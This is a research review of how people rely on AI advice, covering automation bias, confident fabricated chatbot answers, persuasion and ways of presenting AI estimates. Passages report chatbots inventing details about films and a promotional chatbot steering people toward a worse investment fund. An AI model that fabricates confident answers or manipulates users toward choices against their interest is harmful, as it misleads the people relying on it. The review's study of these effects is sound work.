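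The study is small, and Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Another 11 people chose to work without AI, so they aren't a fair comparison group. The coin flips make up for much of this, because the analysts being compared had agents that differed only in which side they took, and an effect of 72 points is too large to be due to chance.

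### Does expertise protect people?

The best direct comparison between novices and experts comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans while viewing an AI's suggested category. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

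| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI was wrong but almost none when it was right, because even the least experienced could accept a correct suggestion. So the experts were better at telling good advice from bad, but even they misread more than half of the scans that the AI got wrong.

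AI advice may also do the most harm to the decisions of the most skilled people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who used an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six is a very small group, but the result is plausible because a tool is more likely to worsen a judgement that was already good.

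Other studies provide limited evidence on whether expertise protects people from bad AI advice. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience protected people from biased recommendations, but few of their participants were likely to have had much. A dozen licensed nurses are too few to compare with 450 students. AI Frontiers reports, however, that across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The doctors and analysts were all qualified, so their results show that training doesn't prevent people from following an AI, but not whether untrained people would have followed it more.

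There is only weak evidence that skill with the AI, as distinct from skill at the job, helps. In Brodeur's experiment, AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found their first errors faster than those with less, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The doctors were clearly still susceptible to planted errors after 20 hours of AI training.

Experts may be less aware than novices of what has influenced them. The Transmitter also recounts an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement. A listing price is not AI advice, but the agents' explanations resemble those of the analysts who did not mention the AI.

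### What simulated tasks leave out

Experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. Half of the misled doctors' cases contained planted errors, as did 30% of the radiologists' scans. Researchers need this many errors to measure their effect, but it makes the results hard to apply to a workplace. Suppose a reader gets 35 fewer answers right per hundred cases where the advice is wrong. The reader would lose about ten or eleven correct answers per hundred cases overall if 30% of the advice were wrong, but fewer than one if only 2% were.

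Rarer errors might also be harder to catch. In models of effort crowd-out, people check less when checking rarely helps, so a doctor who has seen a thousand good recommendations could be more likely to accept the next bad one than a doctor in a one-hour trial. But someone who uses the same tool for months can learn which cases it gets wrong, and none of these experiments lasted long enough for that to happen.

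The stakes were also low. Nursing students' wrong ratings harmed no patients, and the participants on Prolific didn't have to answer to rejected applicants. People responsible for real decisions might check the AI's advice more carefully, but their workload might leave them less time to do it. Wilson and colleagues set their four-minute limit to match the minute or so recruiters typically spend on each CV.

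Real workers can also get information that is unavailable in a simulation. A nurse can go to the bedside, a recruiter can phone an applicant, and either can ask a colleague. These checks would catch some of the mistakes people made when they had only a screen to go by. They would help less if an AI had written the job requirements, because applicants excluded by those requirements would not be on the recruiter's shortlist to phone.

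## Do chatbots make wrong answers harder to reject?

Chatbots can lead people to accept wrong answers most of the time, but it isn't clear that their fluent text is the reason. A label alone can also be hard to reject. An AI misled radiologists reading breast scans just by suggesting a category.

When an AI explains its answer, people can check the explanation as well as the case itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz question that asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. A player who read the explanation could redo the arithmetic and find that the element midway between boron (number 5) and fluorine (number 9) is nitrogen (number 7).

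But text can also include invented details that make a wrong answer look well informed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) had a chatbot answer questions about films. Asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her "practical and resourceful nature". She actually drives a Toyota Aygo. Chatbots also tend not to say when they don't know something, so people often get a confident answer where a more careful adviser would give none.

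### Questions the chatbot got wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say "I don't know". Online text rarely mentions these details, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to make something up. Only some participants had access to the chatbot.

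In the first experiment, the chatbot answered live but failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the other four, participants saw one of three answers the chatbot had given earlier to the same question, chosen at random. Participants chose whether to consult the chatbot in the first four experiments, but in the fifth its answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search engines.

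The last three experiments also varied pay. About half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows each kind of response as a share of all questions. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the first two experiments.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
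|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know". When they weren't paid, they were right about a third as often as people without the chatbot. In the fifth experiment, the share of questions that unpaid participants got wrong rose from 38% to 92%.

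Unpaid participants with the chatbot did about as well as if they had simply copied it. They were right 7% to 11% of the time, and copying every answer would have been right 6% to 11% of the time. That second figure is a range because one or two of the 18 stored answers would count as right after all under the paper's marking scheme. One gave the right colour for a turtle. The other put the football team in white, which was acceptable, but added blue trim, so it is unclear whether it would count.

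The third experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without the chatbot or pay, their average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of answers they got right. With the chatbot, their average confidence was 76, but they got only 10% right.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In the third experiment, paid participants consulted the chatbot on 82% of questions and unpaid participants on 91%. In the fourth, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, the figures were 76% and 88%. Paid participants with the chatbot gave five to seven more correct answers per hundred questions than unpaid participants with it, but still did much worse than people without it.

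Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if you are more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, paid participants with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their answers would have cost them about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for paid participants without the chatbot. Anyone who said "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing.

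### What mostly wrong advice can show

When an AI is usually right, following it is often sensible, so it is hard to tell good judgement from blind acceptance. Marcoccia and colleagues removed most of the benefit of following the advice, so their experiments show clearly that people can adopt an AI's wrong answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know" or answered correctly.

It may have been reasonable for participants to accept the advice. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the chatbot fail, and their experience with other chatbots may have led them to expect mostly right answers.

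A better chatbot would have reversed the effect on accuracy. Unaided participants were right on fewer than a third of the questions, so people who copied an AI that was right half the time would have done better. Marcoccia and colleagues also put the six questions to other models, and in the sample answers they published, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five. Someone who copied either model's answers would have been right 83% of the time.

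The experiments also cannot measure how well people tell right advice from wrong. The AI's advice was almost always wrong, so someone who rejected all of it would have appeared to be an excellent judge. The paper leaves open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the AI were usually correct.

It is also unclear why people gave up right answers. Some may have remembered the film correctly and let the chatbot change their mind, while others may have read its answer without trying to remember, which would be effort crowd-out. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's would have helped to separate the two.

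Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. The experiments didn't test this, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person or in the form of bare labels ("Fiat 500"). The results are much stronger evidence about what happens when a chatbot gives a wrong answer than about whether its prose is the cause.

### Right and wrong answers from the same AI

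Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI's answer override one's own judgement. In their experiments, they secretly varied whether the AI was right. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people said "I don't know".

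Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, report separately how often people took up an AI's suggestions when it was right and when it was wrong. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. For each one, 46 people recruited online saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. Xu and colleagues used only the questions on which the model was least confident, where a person's judgement should help most. They compared the results with those of other people who answered the same questions without suggestions.

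| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a suggestion | 77% | 61% |
| Correct without the suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Correct with the suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |

"AI right" here means the model's most common answer over 20 attempts was correct. People adopted suggestions somewhat more often in those cases, so they showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they still adopted a suggestion in most cases where the model was wrong.

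The 61% overstates how often people accepted a wrong answer, because one of the two suggestions could be right even when the model's usual answer was wrong. Of the people who adopted a suggestion in these cases, 22% ended up correct. The other 78% adopted a wrong one, which is about 48% of everyone in these cases. Some of them might have given the same wrong answer anyway.

The suggestions significantly improved accuracy only when the AI was right, which Xu and colleagues interpret as over-reliance. But wrong suggestions shouldn't be expected to improve accuracy, and these didn't measurably reduce it. Most people would have got these questions wrong on their own. Those who rejected the suggestions were correct only 28.9% of the time, so rejecting a wrong answer often meant giving a different wrong answer. Saying "I don't know" would have helped them more than scepticism alone.

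The averages hide harm on some questions. On 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong, most people who saw them answered incorrectly, while most people without them answered correctly. On another 18 where both were wrong, most people who saw the suggestions answered correctly.

How easily people could check a suggestion seemed to affect how they used it. For a question about a long story, a suggested answer could point the reader to the right passage. On tedious tasks, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression, people seemed to use the suggestion as a shortcut. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

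### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, reports three experiments in which people who dislike AI rejected its advice no more often than other people did. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, published the experiments in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*.

More than 1,250 people took part in investment tasks with real money at stake. They first said whether they preferred financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Next, they looked at the investment options and made a provisional decision. Each then received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change the amount they invested. Musso and Kappes measured the adviser's influence by how far people moved from their first decision.

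People shifted toward the advice about equally whether the adviser was an AI or a human. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. The authors suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to whether a particular piece of advice seems useful.

The experiments didn't test whether the AI's advice was good, so they can't show that people over-relied on it. If both kinds of adviser were equally reliable, giving them equal weight was sensible. But the experiments do show that what people say about AI is a poor predictor of whether they will follow its advice.

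High trust in a chatbot doesn't always lead to influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Donations were similar in all three groups.

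A chatbot swayed people towards a bad choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which always paid more than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the share fell from 64% to 34% and that the study had 3,700 participants.

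Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice. According to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), this knowledge did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence on them. Human advisers who were paid for persuading participants also moved them towards the promoted fund, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

The AI was more influential than people in the Bayreuth experiment but only about as influential as people in the London ones. Conversation may explain the difference. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, apparently because they expected it to be harder to persuade than a person. Arguing makes people think of reasons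 for their existing view, so those who argued less were easier to persuade.

The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told people that the AI could change its position, and when people got a message they couldn't reply to. The London participants seem to have received that kind of one-way recommendation, while the Bayreuth participants chatted with their adviser. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this difference is only a possible explanation.

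Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident after AI advice contradicted their judgement, especially if they rejected the advice. In the film experiments, by contrast, the chatbot made people much more confident. Many of those participants probably had no firm answer of their own, so the chatbot supplied one instead of contradicting them.

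### Quiz teams that did much better with AI

Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in nine teams across two tournaments. Each team picked two AI teammates at a time from a pool of 16. On the questions relevant here, a team first agreed on its own guess, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first guess | 42.8% |
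| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams achieved complementarity by a wide margin. They did better than they would have by always following whichever of their two AIs was right, because they also knew some answers that both AIs got wrong. They switched from a right guess to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt an AI's right answer.

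The conditions favoured teamwork. The question writers wrote problems to expose different weaknesses in people and AIs. The players were experts, could discuss each answer, and had committed to a guess before seeing the advice. The film participants had none of these advantages.

But both groups deferred to an AI when they were stuck. The quiz teams had no guess, or weren't confident in their guess, on about half the questions, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of these cases. Deferring helped the quiz teams and hurt the film participants, mainly because the quiz teams' AIs were usually right and the film participants' AI almost never was.

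The teams also learned which AIs to trust. When the AIs disagreed, the share of cases where teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The film participants saw only six questions and had no comparable chance to learn.

Having two AIs could also mislead the teams. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right guess more than 10% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong guess, the team did not switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

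In recordings of the games, players gave an AI's explanation as their reason for only about 4% of revised guesses, while they cited agreement between the AIs for 55%. But Gor and colleagues also analysed the explanations and found that players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or wording similar to the question's. A coherent explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right.

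Whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was the only one of the strongest predictors to appear on both lists. In one game, one of the two AIs agreed with the team's guess with 95% confidence, and the other disagreed with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second AI's correct answer because its explanation quoted the question.

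## Have other studies found that a less accurate or less detailed adviser works better?

Other studies give little support to the idea that people decide better with a less accurate AI. They give more support to two ideas easily confused with it, that people decide better with a less detailed AI or with one that makes most of its mistakes when it reports being unsure. For example, a weather app that is wrong more often might prompt people to look out of the window. A less detailed app would show "rain" instead of "62% chance of rain". An app that makes most of its mistakes on days when it reports being unsure would let people know when to look for themselves. Each change could help for a different reason, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

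### Less accurate automation

Psychologists were varying the reliability of automated systems decades before modern AI. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose system's reliability switched.

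This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. Some people in the group that did worse had a consistently unreliable system, so the result suggests that unpredictability, rather than a higher error rate, keeps people watching.

The effect also disappeared when people only had to monitor the system. They then caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also had only one task, so competing tasks can't explain why they spent less time on each application when they had the more accurate AI.

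An aid can also be so unreliable that people would do better without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon. When an aid is more reliable than the person, it improves performance, though by less than if the person always followed it. As the aid becomes less reliable, people rely on it less, but still too much. Below a reliability of about 75%, they may keep using an aid that they would do better to ignore. On this evidence, a less accurate aid makes people somewhat more independent but leads to worse decisions.

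A more recent comparison had a similar result. In the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues analysed, people with the stronger chatbot were right 5.6 percentage points more often than people with the weaker one. The stronger chatbot was about ten points more accurate on its own, so its users gained a little over half of that advantage. The recruiters gained nothing from a similar difference in AI accuracy.

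### Less detailed advice for loan specialists

The best evidence that less detail can help comes from lending. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, who judged real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The lender's records show whether each applicant repaid on time, and about 66% did.

For each application, the specialists saw the size of the loan and its repayments, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. They approved or denied each application, and earned 10 cents for approving someone who repaid or denying someone who didn't. After ten practice applications, each specialist judged ten more under each of five conditions, in random order.

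| What the specialists saw from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The chance of repayment, as a percentage | 69.8% |
| Whether the chance was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the chance was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the chance was above 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists did best when they saw only whether the chance of repayment was above 50%. They did four points better than those who saw the exact percentage, or 2.9 points better after adjusting for differences between the applications (95% interval about 0.2 to 5.6). The benefit is probably real but could be small.

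The messages based on 30% and 70% were no better than having no AI, so less detail did not help in itself. The 50% message also did not work by making people try harder, the mechanism Dell'Acqua proposed for the recruiters. Specialists took about 43 seconds per application when they saw that message, three seconds less than when they saw the percentage.

Even with the best message, the specialists made about eight more mistakes per hundred than the AI, which was right 82% of the time. The AI had all the information in the applications, and Dreyfuss and Hoong found that the specialists' own opinions added nothing to its predictions. The specialists would have done best by approving every applicant the AI put above 50% and denying everyone below.

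### Why 50%?

Less detailed advice can help people who give their own opinion too much weight. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, and a loan specialist's own impression is 30%. If the specialist starts from a 50% chance and treats the two estimates as independent evidence, the combined chance of repayment is about 39%, so the specialist wrongly denies the loan.

Now suppose the specialist sees only that the chance is above 50%, and knows that applicants in this group repay 80% of the time. Because this message groups a borderline applicant with stronger ones, the combined odds are better than three to two in favour, and the specialist approves.

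The same grouping can do harm. If the AI estimates 95% and the specialist 10%, the specialist would approve the applicant after seeing the exact figure but not after seeing the vaguer message. The overall effect depends on how common each kind of case is. In the invented example, the specialist approves applicants at 60% whom they rate between 20% and 40% only with the vaguer message, and applicants at 95% whom they rate between 5% and 20% only with the exact figure. The second kind of case is probably rarer, since few specialists would rate such a strong applicant so low.

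Dreyfuss and Hoong chose the threshold by asking what someone should do if they had only the AI's estimate. Approving is worthwhile when the expected gain from a good loan is at least as large as the expected loss from a bad one:

chance of repayment ≥ loss from a bad loan ÷ (gain from a good loan + loss from a bad loan)

In the experiment, each kind of mistake cost 10 cents, so the threshold was 50%. If a bad loan lost four times as much as a good loan earned, the threshold would be 80%.

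This threshold isn't necessarily the best one to use in a message. Raising it from 50% to 60% changes the advice for applicants between those figures, and also changes who follows the advice. "Above 60%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%", so it persuades more sceptical specialists, but "below 60%" is a weaker warning than "below 50%". As the threshold rose, the specialists approved a larger share of the applicants the AI endorsed.

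Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the simple threshold is close to the best one under two main conditions. A small change in the threshold must have little effect on how many people follow the message, and the people who follow it must have roughly the same impressions, on average, as everyone else. If these conditions hold to within a small error ε, the best threshold differs from the simple one by at most a constant times ε.

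The proof compares thresholds only with one another, not with the full percentage. Dreyfuss and Hoong can prove that a two-category message beats the full percentage only when whoever designs the message knows the specialist's own impression of each case. Otherwise, an experiment is needed to find out which works better.

The most suitable message also varies from person to person. Men and women did equally well without AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each specialist's threshold based on their past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, though they did not test this on new decisions. Given the choice, 69 specialists wanted the percentage, 45 wanted a two-way message and 35 wanted no AI.

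### Full detail for fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached the opposite conclusion about detail. They asked people to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

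Their method depends on a curve, V(*x*), which shows how often people are right after seeing an estimate of *x*. For example, V(50%) was 62% because people could look things up even when the AI's estimate was no better than a coin toss.

Whether people should see the AI's exact estimate depends on the shape of this curve. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 50% and another at 90%. If people see the exact estimate for each statement, their average accuracy is halfway between V(50%) and V(90%). If they see only the average of the two estimates, their accuracy on both statements is V(70%). When the curve is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle, the halfway point lies above the curve, so showing the exact estimates is better. When the curve bulges upwards, showing only the average is better.

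People can be more accurate when the AI is less certain, because a confident AI can lead them to stop checking. In the worked example of Dell'Acqua's model, checking always finds the truth, and the effort it takes is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. When the AI's estimate is between 10% and 90%, people check and are right 100% of the time. Just outside that range they stop checking, and their accuracy drops to 90%. Making the AI's most confident estimates less precise could then keep them checking.

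Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States through Prolific in July 2024 to find the curve's real shape. Each participant judged 30 statements from a database in which about 65% were true. GPT-4o provided the AI estimates without internet access, while participants had a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

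The measured curve looked convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against this. People did better than the AI when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they did worse than if they had accepted its verdict, because they gave its confident estimates too little weight.

This suggested selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people handle the rest. Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict how well five designs would work and tested the predictions in September 2024 on about 2,000 new participants.

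| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, and people see the AI's estimate for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, and people see no estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

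Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. Selective automation also beat full automation, which would have been right 73.3% of the time. Almost all of that gain came from people deciding the doubtful cases on their own. Showing them the AI's estimate for those cases made a difference of only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Reducing the estimate to three levels neither helped nor hurt. The levels resembled traffic lights, but people saw the average estimate for each level (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour, to avoid any effect of wording.

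### Why didn't effort crowd-out matter more?

Fact-checkers put in less effort when they saw the AI's estimate. They used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% without AI, and clicked the Google link less often. Agarwal and colleagues report that effort fell by 9% to 11%, although the drop calculated from their time figures is closer to 8%. Fact-checkers cut back most when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time when its estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

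Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort made people's own information only 0.1 points less accurate overall. The largest loss was 2.7 points, on statements that the AI rated as probably false. By comparison, seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 3.5 points.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment and Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters agree quite well when both compare people with AI to people without it. The fact-checking experiment found a fall of 9% to 11%, and recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were about 7% faster than unaided recruiters. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a fall of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but the 40% compares recruiters who had different AIs.

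The fact-checkers' larger problem was overconfidence in their own research. 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the fact-checkers' accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if they had given their own information the right weight, but by only 0.1 if they had given the AI's estimate the right weight.

### Would a better AI change the answer?

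Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to predict performance with a more accurate AI, assuming people would respond to a given estimate in the same way. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything and see its estimate | Best design | Cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
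| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

People's accuracy rises with the AI's, but more slowly. With GPT-4o, they are slightly more accurate than the AI alone. With the best version of GPT-5.6 Sol, they are more than three points less accurate than the AI alone, because they still override some of its confident estimates. With that version, full automation comes within half a point of the best design, which still leaves about one case in seven to people, but mostly cases in which they are barely better than the AI.

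These are predictions, and the method was almost certain to produce this pattern, because a more informative AI always leads to better decisions if V(x) is convex and stays fixed. The calculation doesn't account for how people's behaviour might change after they had used a very accurate AI for a while, such as by stopping web searches.

It probably also understates how good GPT-5.6 Sol is. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the statements the model supposedly got wrong and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that proportion holds, the model was wrong in about 5% of its verdicts, not 14%, and people would have even less to add.

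### Mistakes in the right places

Two equally accurate AIs can differ greatly in how much they help a person, because an AI's mistakes do no harm when the person ignores its advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, therefore argue that an AI should be most accurate where people will accept its advice, even if this makes it less accurate elsewhere.

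In their model, a person sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs *β*, and solving the case takes effort worth *λ*. If the person is right with probability *a* when working alone, they accept the recommendation whenever:

AI's confidence ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

This example applies the rule from *When Thinking Pays Off* to each case separately. It uses an invented person who is right 80% of the time alone, with β = 1 and λ = 0.1. They accept any recommendation with at least 75% confidence. The table compares two AIs they might work with on 100 cases.

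| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident recommendations | 40, of which 38 are right | 60, of which 57 are right |
| Unsure recommendations | 60, of which 42 are right | 40, of which 20 are right |
| AI-alone accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the person solves | 60 | 40 |
| Team accuracy | 86% | 89% |

AI B is less accurate than AI A, but the person makes better decisions with it and does less work. Two of its three extra mistakes fall in cases that the person solves anyway, and its confident recommendations are as reliable as AI A's and cover more cases. AI B helps because the person can safely pay less attention. This is almost the reverse of the explanation for the recruiter result, in which the AI's errors help by making people pay more attention.

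Bansal and colleagues tried to build such AIs for four real prediction problems: two on credit risk, one on whether offenders would reoffend, and one on whether hospital patients would die. For each problem, they trained the most accurate AI they could, then retrained it to maximise the team's expected payoff. No people took part. The simulated user followed the rule above and, in the main test, was always right when working alone.

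The payoff from the actual decisions fell on all four problems, for both kinds of AI that Bansal and colleagues trained. On one of the credit problems, the simpler AI learned to be unsure about every applicant, which left all the decisions to the person and reduced this payoff from 0.575 to 0.5. The expected payoff mostly rose, but that measure rises when an AI becomes more confident in the right answer, even if the decision stays the same.

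The trouble was partly that the training method optimised the wrong measure. Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively for simple AIs that raised the actual payoff and found some, but the gains on new cases from the real datasets were at most 0.007. A less accurate AI can therefore be a better teammate, but this work doesn't show that the advantage is large in practice.

### An AI that agrees when people are confident

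Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) also consider trust in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*. They assume that people ignore the AI's advice when they feel confident, but still notice whether it agrees with them. The more often it does, the more likely they are to follow it when they are unsure. An AI that specialises in cases people find hard might contradict them on cases where they feel confident, and so lose their trust before they need its help.

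The proposed solution is to train two AIs. One imitates people's judgements in cases where they are confident, and the other specialises in cases where they are unsure. For each case, the person sees the recommendation of whichever AI is more confident.

Amin and colleagues tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated people's decisions using 4,644 answers from a pilot study. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

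| AI | AI-alone accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Imitates people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialises where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One AI trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two AIs combined | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The results for two of the single AIs support the idea that a less accurate AI can be a better teammate. The AI trained for team accuracy was almost five points less accurate than the standard AI, but the simulated people did nearly two points better with it. They also did slightly better with the specialist, which was almost nine points less accurate than the standard AI.

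The best design does not support the idea that a less accurate adviser works better, because its two AIs together were also by far the most accurate adviser. Someone who always followed them would have been right 82.6% of the time, more than seven percentage points better than the team. Amin and colleagues stopped training each AI once it reached roughly human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute, but a company could train a better one.

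The design also has a drawback that the simulation leaves out. An AI that imitates people's confident judgements will repeat the ones that are wrong. This does no harm in the simulation, because people there ignore the AI when they are confident. A real person might take the AI's agreement as confirmation and become even less likely to reconsider.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

The most likely reason is that people had useful information the AI lacked in only one of the experiments. The loan specialists knew nothing useful beyond what the AI had already used, so the best message was the one that got them to follow the AI. The fact-checkers could search the web but GPT-4o could not, so they needed to know how much to trust each estimate and when to do their own research.

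The two papers' findings are more similar than their headline results suggest. Agarwal and colleagues also found that if the only aim were to make people follow the AI, the best message would be a two-way signal like the one that worked for the loan specialists.

Dreyfuss and Hoong offer a more technical version of this explanation. The V(x) method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption can fail when people and the AI draw on the same evidence, as the loan specialists and their AI did. It was more reasonable for the fact-checkers, whose estimates were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones).

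The fact-checking experiment also did not test the design that helped in lending, which was a plain message saying whether the estimate was above 50%.

Expertise is a less convincing explanation. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own evidence slightly too little. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 80% of the weight it deserved and their own 160%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while the reverse is true of amateurs. But the loan specialists, who were also professionals, gave their own impressions far too much weight.

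Experience may change the kinds of mistakes people make more than it prevents mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging tutors' responses, novices trusted the AI more than experts did, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to accept its mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

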